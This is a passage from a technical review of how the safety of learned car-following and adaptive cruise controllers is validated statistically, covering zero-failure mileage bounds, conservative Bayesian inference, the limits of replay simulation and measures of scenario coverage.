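Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the best-known calculation of this kind, for the American research organisation RAND. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Applying the zero-failure formula to that rate gives

n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

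Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale, because existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compared the required distance with Waymo's total at the time, which was 20 million miles, or about 7% of it.

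The 275 million miles is also an optimistic figure, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet 20% safer would average 2.4 and have only a 9% chance of none, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer than human drivers.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because the tester has to distinguish between two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement on human drivers. Volvo's model also gave 5 billion miles, but for a 50% improvement, and a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye gave 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper criticises all three models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figure of 275 million miles avoids this problem because it comes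 from the formula for zero failures.

These figures are for cars that drive themselves. With ACC, an attentive driver can still brake, so the controller doesn't have to meet the human fatality rate. But the arithmetic is the same, and a very low rate is just as hard to demonstrate by waiting for failures.

### What weakens the bound

All these bounds assume independent trials, but car-following events from the same road at the same time are not independent. FollowNet's Interstate 80 events come from a single 15-minute period starting at 4:00 p.m., so many of them may contain the same wave of braking.

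Suppose that every wave reaches ten cars, and that a controller either avoids a collision in all ten or collides in all ten. The 289 NGSIM test events then contain only about 29 independent trials, and the upper bound on the collision rate rises from 1.0% to 9.8%. Real events are probably less closely linked than this, but the calculation shows how much the bound can depend on assuming that events are independent.

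In the test by Li and Okhrin, four of the five pairs drove on the same stretch of road within the same 100 seconds, so even the bound of 45% is too optimistic.

Drawing many events from the same site causes a similar problem. highD covers only six sites. More events from them would lower the bound for those sites, but would be weak evidence about a road with sharper bends or a different speed limit. If each site counts as one trial, six sites without a collision give an upper bound of 39% on the share of similar sites where a test of this size would produce a collision.

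Tuning on the test data also weakens the bound. Li and Okhrin trained versions of their controller with ten different proportions of recorded human driving, and chose the one that performed best behind a single leader in a 150-second recording from Italy. They then used the same recording to compare that version with other controllers. This reuse favoured the chosen version, whose lowest TTC was 3.4 s, against 0.5 s for a version without human data. Their test on Interstate 80 is fairer to the other learned controllers because they used those recordings for neither training nor selection. The IDM had an advantage there because they fitted its parameters to the evaluation data.

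A zero-collision result is weak evidence if the tester trained several controllers and reported only the best one. A controller whose true collision rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of a collision-free test. With ten such controllers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one has a collision-free test is 40%.

The correction is to divide the 5% by the number of versions tried, m:

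m · (1 − p)^n = 0.05

When a controller is chosen from ten versions, the upper bound on its collision rate after n collision-free trials becomes 5.3/n instead of 3/n. For 60, the number of training rounds from which Zhu and colleagues chose their controller, it is 7.1/n. The increase is modest, and the bound holds even if the versions fail on the same events. But readers can calculate it only if the researchers report how many versions they tried. It also doesn't hold if a designer looks at the test collisions, changes the reward and trains again, because the later versions then depend on the test. Testing those versions on a fresh set of events avoids this problem.

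Finally, the bound applies only to the software that was tested. Jackson and colleagues point out that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, likewise note that changing most modules of a self-driving car means, in principle, repeating the whole validation. Retraining a neural network can change its output for every input, so a retrained controller counts as a new one even if its code is the same.

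### Why two zeros cannot be ranked

In FollowNet, the DDPG controller, the IDM and the GHR model all had zero collisions in 12,136 test events. This gives them the same upper bound on the collision rate, but their true rates could be very different. Suppose one controller collides once in 100,000 events and another collides ten times as often. The first has an 89% chance of no collisions in a test of this size, and the second has a 30% chance. If their failures are unrelated, there is about a one in four chance that neither collides.

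When two controllers drive the same events, only the events in which exactly one of them collides can help to rank them. If the controllers are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that collides in such an event. One collision against none, as with the LSTM and the DDPG controller on Waymo, is therefore no evidence of a difference, because one of the two had to have it. On NGSIM, the LSTM had five collisions and the DDPG controller none. If they were equally safe, the chance of all five falling on the LSTM would be 1 in 32, or 3%, which is reasonable evidence that the DDPG controller is safer there. If neither controller collides, their collision counts can't be used to rank them.

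*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* shows how uninformative such a tie can be. It compares twelve ways of combining what several vehicles have learned into one controller. All twelve have a no-collision rate of 100% when no vehicle sends corrupted updates. When some do, many of the rates fall below 15%, while others stay at 100%.

When two controllers have the same number of collisions, near misses can help to distinguish them. In all five Interstate 80 events, the controller that Li and Okhrin trained with human data kept its time to collision (TTC) above 3.5 s. The version trained without human data fell to 2.0 s in one event, but in another its minimum was 7.9 s, compared with 6.4 s for the version trained with human data. These differences in driving style are useful, but inferring a difference in collision rates from them requires a further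 argument about how often a low TTC ends in a crash.

### Adding engineering knowledge

An engineer could object that these bounds ignore how the controller is built, and that a controller with a simple backup brake that engineers have checked line by line should need less testing than one without. Jackson and colleagues make this objection to statistical testing in general, arguing that it doesn't let designers use what they know about a system's structure and doesn't focus on the system's weakest points.

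One response is to split the collision rate into parts that are easier to measure. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a car that has to stop for stationary objects, with a target of less than one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose traffic data show less than one object per 100 km, and tests show the car fails to detect an object in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one collision per 100,000 km.

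Testing the whole car on the road would take about 300,000 km without a collision. Testing detection separately takes only a few thousand approaches without a missed detection, and the tester can place the objects. The two uncertainties add up, so 97.5% confidence in each part gives 95% confidence in the result. The argument also assumes that the test objects are at least as hard to detect as those on real roads.

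The other response is Bayesian. The assessor expresses what they know about the unknown failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test result. However, few people can defend a complete distribution, and after a test with no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may contain optimistic assumptions that nobody intended.

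Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only three things:

- ε, the failure rate that the engineers aimed for
- θ, the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets this goal
- a floor below which the failure rate cannot go, because even perfect software can't prevent a burst tyre.

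Infinitely many priors fit this description. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. For a claim that the rate is below p, and a test of n miles without failure, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at the goal ε. It puts the rest at p, where a system that misses the target is hardest to catch. The confidence after the test is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

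Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem. The claim is that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The engineers aimed to make them 100 times safer, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The odds before the test are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The driving only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

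The same formula works for car-following events. Suppose the engineers aimed for one collision in 100,000 events, and the claim is that the rate is below one in 1,000. The rule of three requires about 3,000 clean events. Conservative Bayesian inference requires about 760 if the initial confidence is 90%, 2,970 if it is 50%, and 5,200 if it is 10%. The 1,881 clean events in highD would be enough at 90% initial confidence, but not at 50% or 10%.

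So most of the saving comes from the initial confidence, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from verification of simple safety subsystems, simulation, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. For a learned controller, the strongest evidence would probably come from verifying a safety override that does not rely on learning. The assessor must not count the same evidence twice. If the replay test justifies the 90% initial confidence, it can't also supply the collision-free events.

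The method never supports a failure rate below the original goal, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. It still assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles, and Zhao and colleagues leave related failures to future work.

### One failure, or a new version

A single failure increases the required mileage much more under conservative Bayesian inference than under the classical bound. In the RAND problem, one death raises the classical requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. With conservative Bayesian inference and 90% initial confidence, the requirement rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles.

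This is because the worst-case prior changes. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10^15 miles. If the cars were really that safe, a death during the test would be almost impossible, so seeing one is strong evidence that they are not. The conservative method has to allow for the possibility that the whole 90% was confidence in such near-perfect cars. The first death then removes much of that confidence, and restoring it takes a great deal of driving without another death.

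Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing a new software version needs when an old version has already been tested. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million.

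The last figure is more than the old version originally needed because the assessor's knowledge has changed. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but has only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city. For a retrained ACC controller, it suggests that a belief that the controller is "probably no worse" is a poor substitute for repeating the test, especially since replaying the same events takes so little effort.

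### The limit for very high reliability

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could never demonstrate the reliability required of software in aircraft and nuclear plants. A typical target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average with one system, and 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

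They also rejected the popular shortcut of fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues add that an improving trend is weak evidence of how reliable the latest version is, because any update can make a system worse.

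Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same period. They showed that if an assessor starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failing, the probability that it will run that long again without failing is only about one half. For the DDPG controller, 51 collision-free hours in FollowNet would give about even odds of another 51. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that assessors can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

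Modest levels of reliability can still be useful to demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in all. Butler and Finelli call a system moderately reliable if it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Demonstrating that takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which is 59 times the driving time in FollowNet's test sets, but 100 test cars could do it in 30 hours each.

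## What the replay simulation leaves out

The confidence bounds for FollowNet describe a simulated car. They apply to a real car only as far as the simulation resembles real driving. A replay test simplifies driving in several ways, most of which make collisions rarer than they would be on the road, though a few make them more common.

### Perfect sensing and instant brakes

In a replay test, the controller receives the exact gap and speeds at every step, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a controller was trained in a simulator on a complete, clean overhead view of its surroundings. The real vehicle had only a forward-facing camera, so software had to reconstruct the overhead view from the camera's images, and the result was noisy and had a limited field of view.

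ACC needs much less information than that, but small errors in the closing speed still matter. Suppose the gap is 15 m and the follower is closing at 2.5 m/s, so the TTC is 6 s. If the sensor underestimates the closing speed by 0.5 m/s, the TTC appears to be 7.5 s. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used penalises only a TTC below 7 s, so it would have given their controller no safety incentive to brake. Overestimating the closing speed makes the car brake unnecessarily, which can't cause a collision in a test with no vehicle behind it.

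The simulated car also carries out every command at once. *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) describes a test in which an ACC controller was trained on a point mass and then run on a slower-reacting car. Commands took 0.2 s to have any effect on this car. Its acceleration then lagged with a time constant of 0.5 s, so it took another 0.5 s to get about 63% of the way to the commanded value.

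The leader drove at a constant 30 m/s. With only the delay or only the lag, the follower still settled at the intended gap, though less smoothly. With both, the gap kept oscillating between 0.22 m too short and 0.73 m too long.

An oscillation of under a metre is harmless behind a steady leader, but the delay and lag matter more when the leader brakes hard. The table below uses the early follower from the worked example, which began braking 0.5 s after the leader and ended up 3 m behind it. The controller commands braking at the same moment in every row, and only the car's response changes.

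| Simulated car | Delay | Lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0 | 0 | 3.0 m left |
| Delay only | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.6 m left |
| Hybrid (Toyota Prius) | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | Collision at about 7 km/h |
| Petrol car | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | Collision at about 20 km/h |

A controller can learn to compensate for a car that responds slowly to commands. Lin and colleagues retrained theirs with two additional inputs, the car's actual acceleration and the commands it had not yet carried out, and the controller again performed close to the theoretical optimum. FollowNet's DDPG controller receives only the gap and the speeds, so it has no information about braking it has already commanded.

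A follow-up from the same group, *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2019), used a detailed model of a Prius with limited engine power and imperfect pedal control. The lead car drove standard speed profiles from fuel-economy and emissions testing. On the most aggressive profile, the gap was up to 27.2 m longer than intended and up to 2.2 m shorter. The largest error was in the safe direction, probably because the follower could not accelerate as hard as the lead car.

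The learned controller handled these differences better overall than model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the car. MPC's combined penalty for gap error, control effort and jerk was 7.5% to 52.2% higher. But MPC kept the gap more accurately on all three profiles, and its higher penalty came from rougher driving. The comparison suggests that learned controllers can tolerate an inaccurate vehicle model, but it doesn't show that they are safer than MPC when the model is wrong.

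Zhu and colleagues' braking limit of 3 m/s², by contrast, can make the test too strict, because a real car can brake much harder.

### A leader that never reacts

Within one lane, it is usually reasonable to assume that the leader would have driven the same way whatever the follower did, because drivers respond mainly to the traffic ahead. For example, a leader that braked for a queue would have braked no matter which car was behind it.

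The assumption is safest when the controller drives much like the recorded human, because the other drivers would then have had little reason to act differently. Chen and colleagues reward their DDPG controller for staying close to the recorded gap, so the fixed leader probably distorts its results less than those of most other controllers.

The replay is more misleading for a controller that leaves a longer gap than the human did. Zhu and colleagues' controller always kept a headway between 1 and 2 s, while the human drivers' headways ranged from near 0 to 6 s. If a human followed at 25 m/s with a headway of 0.7 s (17.5 m) and the controller extends this to 1.7 s (42.5 m), another driver in real traffic might move into the space. A 4.5 m car entering in the middle would leave the follower 19 m, bringing the headway back down to 0.76 s. In the replay, nobody takes the space, so the controller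 keeps a margin it might have lost on the road. This probably makes the collision count too low, especially for cautious controllers.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much cut-ins can change a result. They replayed the recorded drives of lead vehicles on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, with 200 simulated vehicles following each leader in a single lane. In 4% or 10% of the vehicles, a learned controller smoothed out stop-and-go waves by leaving larger gaps. A one-lane replay has no lane changes, so they added a lane-change model for the evaluation and fitted it to data from the same highway. The probability of a cut-in depended on the gap and the leader's speed.

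When lane changes were possible, simulated human drivers moved into some of the gaps. The improvement in fuel economy with 10% of vehicles controlled fell from 29.0% to 18.6% on the recording with the largest savings. On a recording of free-flowing traffic, it rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.4%. Lichtlé and colleagues describe the controller as robust to lane changes. That is fair in that it always saved fuel, but the one-lane replay clearly overstated the benefit in heavy traffic.

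These results are about fuel use. The same lane-change model would be a poor test of collisions because it restricts where a new vehicle can appear so that every cut-in is safe. A collision test would need to include dangerous cut-ins, such as a slower car entering 10 m ahead.

If the controller follows more closely than the human did, the simulated collision rate could be too high or too low, because a driver with a car close behind may speed up, change lanes or brake.

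### No vehicle behind and no driver

FollowNet's events have no vehicle behind the follower. A controller can therefore avoid a collision by braking very abruptly, and the test will not count the rear-end collision this might cause if a driver behind reacts too slowly.

Adding a vehicle behind the controlled car makes the simulation a better test only if that vehicle can crash. Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller with 24 simulated human drivers behind it, but these followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and such drivers rarely collide whatever the car ahead does. A useful test would give the following driver a human reaction time. A controller could also take the following vehicle into account. The one in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) receives that vehicle's speed and distance as inputs, so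 it can in principle learn to brake more gently when the vehicle is close.

Leaving out the human driver makes the test stricter. The late follower in the worked example hit the leader about 3.6 s after the leader started braking. A driver who took over and braked at 8 m/s² as late as 3.2 s into the leader's braking would have just avoided the collision. The collision rate of the controller alone is still useful because it indicates how much the car depends on the driver.

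### Constant speed as a controller

Passing a test is weak evidence that a controller is good if a useless controller can pass it too. In *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020) included a useless controller as a baseline, one that holds its starting speed whatever happens ahead. They took 15 scenarios from highD and 15 from NGSIM's recordings of US Highway 101, chose 20 vehicles in each, and let each driver model control them for 5 s. One of the models was a neural network trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network learns to distinguish simulated from recorded driving and the first learns to produce driving that the second misclassifies as recorded.

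| Driver model | Collisions, highD | Collisions, NGSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0 | 113 ± 18 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 27 ± 3 | 119 ± 16 |
| GAIL network | 15 ± 4 | 53 ± 11 |
| IDM (three versions) | 0 | 0 |

On highD, vehicles that held a constant speed and ignored the traffic had no more collisions than the IDM. Constant speed was also the most accurate prediction of where the real vehicles would be after 5 s, with a typical error of 2.4 m, so the drivers had barely changed speed. A zero-collision result on such short highD events is therefore no evidence that a controller can brake, but the same result on the congested NGSIM scenarios means much more, because constant speed failed there so often.

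FollowNet's highD test is harder than this, mainly because its events last 15 s. If both vehicles hold their speed, the follower hits the leader within 5 s only if the starting TTC is below 5 s, while in a 15-second event a starting TTC of up to 15 s is enough. The longer test also revealed bad controllers, such as the plain neural network.

The constant-speed result covers 300 vehicles for 5 s each, or 25 minutes of driving, so the upper bound on the collision rate would be 1% per vehicle even if the vehicles were independent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also simulated the chosen vehicles together, whereas a replay test puts one follower behind a recorded leader. Their counts are cumulative over the run, so they can't be converted into a rate per vehicle.

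But the idea is easy to apply to any replay test, because simulating a constant-speed car takes hardly any effort. Suppose that car collided in 94 of FollowNet's 1,881 highD events, or 5%. Only those 94 events would have required the controller to act to avoid a collision. If the controller had zero collisions, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 3.1% in events that require a response, compared with 0.16% in all events. Knowing the constant-speed car's collision count would therefore make a zero-collision result much easier to interpret.

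### Errors in the recordings

The replayed leader's motion is only as accurate as the recorded positions. NGSIM gives positions ten times a second, and speed is calculated as the change in position divided by 0.1 s. If one position is 0.1 m too far forward, the calculated speed is 1 m/s too high in one step and 1 m/s too low in the next, and the acceleration is wrong by up to 20 m/s². highD's position errors are below 0.1 m, but it records 25 positions a second, so a 0.1 m error in a single frame would change the calculated speed by 2.5 m/s. Researchers therefore have to smooth the data before replaying it.

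These errors can hide collisions as well as create them. If the measured starting gap is too long, the simulated follower gets room that the human driver did not have.

Zhu and colleagues used Montanino and Punzo's reconstructed version of the Interstate 80 data. Reconstruction replaces physically impossible jumps with motion a car could have made, which should remove most false braking. But the smoothing can also weaken real emergency braking, because a short, sharp peak in deceleration looks much like noise.

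In all 1,341 of Zhu and colleagues' events, the recorded follower's acceleration stayed between −3 and 3 m/s². Most leaders are also following another car in the same traffic, so the leaders in the test probably don't brake harder than the controller can. The collision count can't show whether nobody in those events braked harder than 3 m/s² or the processing removed the harder braking from the data.

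Near misses are also sensitive to measurement errors. In one of the five Interstate 80 events that Li and Okhrin used, the recorded driver's TTC fell to 0.75 s. That could be a real near miss or the result of a measurement error. At a gap of 3 m, a TTC of 0.75 s corresponds to a closing speed of 4 m/s, but if the true closing speed was 2 m/s, the TTC was 1.5 s. A tester could check for this sensitivity by repeating the replay with small random errors added to the leader's motion and seeing whether the number of collisions changes.

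### Controllers in unfamiliar traffic

Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, trained controllers on 70% of the 1,341 Interstate 80 events and tested them on recordings from another road. The baseline was Zhu and colleagues' design. A second version based the reward's safety term on headway instead of TTC, and a third also limited acceleration and braking to make the ride more comfortable. They trained five copies of each version.

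None of the three versions collided in the remaining 30% of the Interstate 80 events. Liu and colleagues then tested them on 1,881 highD events, each 15 s long. The hourly rates below are calculated from the length of the events.

| Controller | Collisions, Interstate 80 | Average collisions, highD | Per event | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 15 | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| New safety term | 0 | 8.5 | 0.45% | 1.1 |
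| New safety term and comfort limit | 0 | 43.25 | 2.3% | 5.5 |

(Neither 8.5 nor 43.25 can be the average of five whole numbers, so some copies may be missing from the results.)

All three versions had zero collisions on familiar traffic, but the comfort limit increased collisions on highD fivefold. Liu and colleagues call this a slight increase and suggest that the limit slows the response in emergencies. A designer who had tested only on Interstate 80 would have seen a smoother ride and no increase in collisions.

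Some of the difference between the two roads could come from the first test's small size. Zero collisions in about 400 events gives an upper bound of 0.7% on the collision rate. A controller that collides in 0.45% of events would pass such a test about one time in six, although all five copies would be less likely to pass. With the comfort limit, the highD rate is far above the bound, so the unfamiliar traffic must have made a difference. FollowNet's DDPG controller, which Chen and colleagues trained on highD, had no collisions in a highD test of the same size, but its reward was also different.

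Liu and colleagues also added random variations to the Interstate 80 leaders and widened their range of speeds. When the range was 50% wider, with speeds from 1.5 to 37 m/s, the baseline averaged 2.4 collisions in the worst case and the version with the new safety term had none. When it was 90% wider, with speeds up to 47 m/s (171 km/h), the baseline averaged 47.2 collisions in the worst case and the other version 46.0, so the new term hardly helped. The "collision rate" in this part of the paper is the share of trained copies that collided at least once, so it can be 1.0 even if most events have no collision.

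Short starting gaps cause similar problems. The learned controller in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* trained with starting gaps within 5 m of the intended one. In tests within this range, its cost was 5.8% above the optimum. When the gap started 10 to 20 m too short, as it might after a cut-in, the excess was 17.2%, and it rose further as the starting gap shrank. MPC stayed within 0.1% of the optimum in both cases because it calculates each response from its model of the car and does not depend on training examples.

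### Richer simulators and real cars

Li and Okhrin replaced the point mass with a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that models tyre friction and takes throttle and brake commands. They used four hours of simulated driving to train a second network to convert the controller's accelerations into pedal positions. The car was more realistic, but the controller still received exact information about the leader.

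One study used a scripted leader trajectory with behaviour that its recordings lacked, including braking at 5 m/s² to a standstill. The controller trained without human data reacted late and came closer to the leader than the controller trained with it. A scripted leader can add hard braking to a replay test without anyone having to record it.

Some learned cruise controllers have driven real cars. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024), in *From Sim to Real*, recorded 772 km of driving on Interstate 24 and used the data to develop controllers for deployment. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe a test of 100 automated vehicles on the same highway. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), which reviews such experiments, dates the test to November 2022 and calls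 it the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

These experiments show that controllers trained with recorded traffic can work on a busy highway, but they are weaker evidence about how often the learned part would collide by itself. In the version that Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues describe, a fixed rule applies the strongest permitted braking whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to 6 s, and they add another safety layer when the controller drives a real car. They were also exploring a design in which the network only chooses the set speed and the car's original ACC keeps the distance. If a car with that design never collided, it would be mostly because of the original ACC.

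### The case for replay tests

Simulating traffic in which every vehicle reacts is more realistic but not necessarily a better test, because it requires a model of each driver, and errors in those models affect the result. Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data* that controllers for smoothing traffic often never reach the road because simulators with many vehicles are so hard to calibrate. Replaying a recorded lead vehicle avoids this problem because its stops and starts come from a real driver.

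Replay tests also need little computation, because each step takes only a few equations. They are repeatable, so two controllers can face exactly the same braking lead vehicle, which is very difficult to arrange on a public road.

Replay tests also expose bad controllers. FollowNet's imitation-trained networks collided in every data set except Lyft. Li and Okhrin's imitation-trained network failed at the start of its test, but it had learned from only about 23 minutes of driving, so its failure is weak evidence about imitation learning in general. These controllers failed even with exact measurements, and FollowNet's failed even though the simulated car responded instantly. Unless a low braking limit or a measurement error caused it, a collision under such favourable conditions is strong evidence against a controller, and much stronger than a collision-free result is in its favour.

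## Which situations the recordings contain

The difficulty of a replay test depends on how the recorded lead vehicles drove. If nearly all of them held a steady speed, thousands of collision-free events are weak evidence that the controller can avoid hitting one that brakes to a standstill.

The highD recordings are a good example, because de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, counted what is in them. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the follower and sorted the traffic around it into ten categories. Six of these concern the vehicle ahead:

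| What the vehicle ahead does | Scenarios in highD | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Cruises | 102,308 | 66% |
| Accelerates | 22,296 | 14% |
| Decelerates | 20,351 | 13% |
| Drives more slowly than the follower, which catches up | 5,052 | 3% |
| Leaves the lane (cut-out) | 3,069 | 2% |
| Enters the lane (cut-in) | 2,992 | 2% |

The 20,351 decelerations include gentle ones, so the number of emergencies is much smaller. Recording more of the same traffic would raise every count but leave each situation's share about the same.

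### Situations that matter for ACC

Six situations are particularly hard for an ACC controller. Some are rare in recordings of steady following, and the extraction rules or the simulation exclude others.

| Situation | Why it is hard | In a replay test of steady following |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | The gap closes within seconds | Possible but rare |
| Cut-in | The gap shrinks at once | Never within an event, though one can begin just after a cut-in |
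| Cut-out revealing a stopped vehicle | A stationary obstacle appears at short range | Never within an event, because the leader changes |
| Approach to a queue | The closing speed is high from the start | Partly removed by filters on standing traffic |
| Low grip | The car needs a longer distance to stop | No effect, because the simulated car never skids |
| Poor visibility | The sensors detect the leader late or inaccurately | No effect, because the controller receives the exact gap |

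The cut-out is probably the least familiar of these situations. If a follower is driving at 100 km/h with a headway of 1.5 s, and its leader swerves out of the lane one second before reaching a stopped car, the follower has about 74 m left. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 48 m, so the follower has to react within 0.9 s. At the 3 m/s² limit that Zhu and colleagues set, it would need 129 m and could not stop in time. ACC does not have to react to stationary objects, so the driver has to handle this case.

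Extraction rules can exclude a situation indirectly. Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, extracted 67,754 events from the Safety Pilot data. They required a follower speed above 5 m/s, a gap of at most 120 m and a duration of more than 30 s. A car travelling faster than 5 m/s covers 120 m in less than 24 s, so no approach to a stationary vehicle can satisfy all three rules. They chose the minimum speed to separate car following from traffic jams, which is sensible for a study of normal driving. But testing a controller on these events doesn't test whether it can stop for a queue that is already stationary.

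### Recorded drivers who avoided the crash

Almost all the recorded events are ones in which a human driver avoided a crash, mostly because crashes are rare. At the American rate of one reported injury per 2.1 million km, the roughly 40,000 km of driving in highD would contain 0.02 reported injuries on average.

A replay test on crash-free recordings measures whether a controller can avoid crashing in situations that a person drove through without crashing. A controller that would crash in exactly the situations in which people crash would have zero collisions in any set of such recordings, however large. Leaving out crashes can also hide a controller's strengths, because the test doesn't measure whether it avoids crashes that people can't.

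The controller also benefits from the human driver's caution before the event. A driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead may ease off early, and the recording then begins with a comfortable gap. The controller starts the replay with this gap, although it has no information about the cars further ahead and might have been following much more closely. Starting each event with a gap the controller had chosen would remove this advantage.

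### Counting bins and tags

The simplest way to measure scenario coverage is to divide the range of situations into bins. A tester could sort events by the follower's speed, the starting gap and the leader's hardest deceleration, and calculate

coverage = (1/B) · Σ min(1, n_b/m)

Here B is the number of physically possible bins, n_b is the number of events in bin b, and m is the number of events the tester wants in each bin. With m = 1, this is the share of bins that contain at least one event.

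Eight speed bands, ten gap bands and six deceleration bands make 480 bins. If only one event in 10,000 (an invented figure) falls in the two hardest deceleration bands, a test of 1,881 events will probably contain none of them. In that case, the 160 hard-braking bins stay empty and coverage can't exceed 67%, even though the test includes nearly everything that happens on an ordinary day.

The width of the bins also matters, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) describe it as a trade-off in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, their review of ways to reduce test driving. Narrow bins require more tests, while wide ones leave more untested between the points. Testing one event per bin assumes that the outcome changes smoothly within the bin, which is not generally true. In the worked example of the braking leader, reacting half a second later turned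 a 3 m gap into a collision.

De Gelder and colleagues use descriptive tags instead of numerical bins. Let C be the set of scenario categories, L the set of tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle behind in the same lane", and N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c that have tag l. Their formula is

coverage(n) = 1/(n·|L|·|C|) · Σ Σ min(n, N(l, c))

where |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories, and the sums run over all of them. With ten categories and 18 tags, highD reaches 100% for n = 10, so every combination occurs at least ten times.

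This result depends on the list of tags. All 18 describe the surrounding vehicles, and none describes weather, light or road grip. If de Gelder and colleagues had added tags for heavy rain, fog, snow and darkness, and no scenario had any of them, coverage would have been 82%.

They also measure the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario. This was about 75% in highD, and adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise it to 100%. They point out that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also raise it to 100%, but would hide the details of interest.

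The list of tags should come from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which a system is designed. Even full coverage of that domain leaves out conditions that drivers meet but the system was not designed for. Betschinske and colleagues found no threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the question to future work.

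### When more data stops changing the picture

Wang and colleagues approach the problem differently, by collecting data until the distribution of a driver's behaviour stops changing. They estimate the distribution of each variable with a smooth curve, placing a small bell curve of width h on every measurement and averaging them:

f_n(x) = 1/(n·h) · Σ κ((x − x_i)/h)

Here κ is the standard normal curve and x_i are the n measurements. They then add m = 2,000 measurements, or 200 s of driving, and calculate how far the new curve is from the old one. For this they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

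KL = ∫ f_(n+m)(x) · ln[f_(n+m)(x)/f_n(x)] dx

Wang and colleagues consider the data sufficient when the divergence changes by no more than 0.0001 from one addition of data to the next. They test the gap, the relative speed, and the follower's speed and acceleration, and use the variable that takes longest to settle. For one driver, the gap settled after 77 minutes and the acceleration after 303. The typical requirement across 46 drivers was about 225 minutes of car following.

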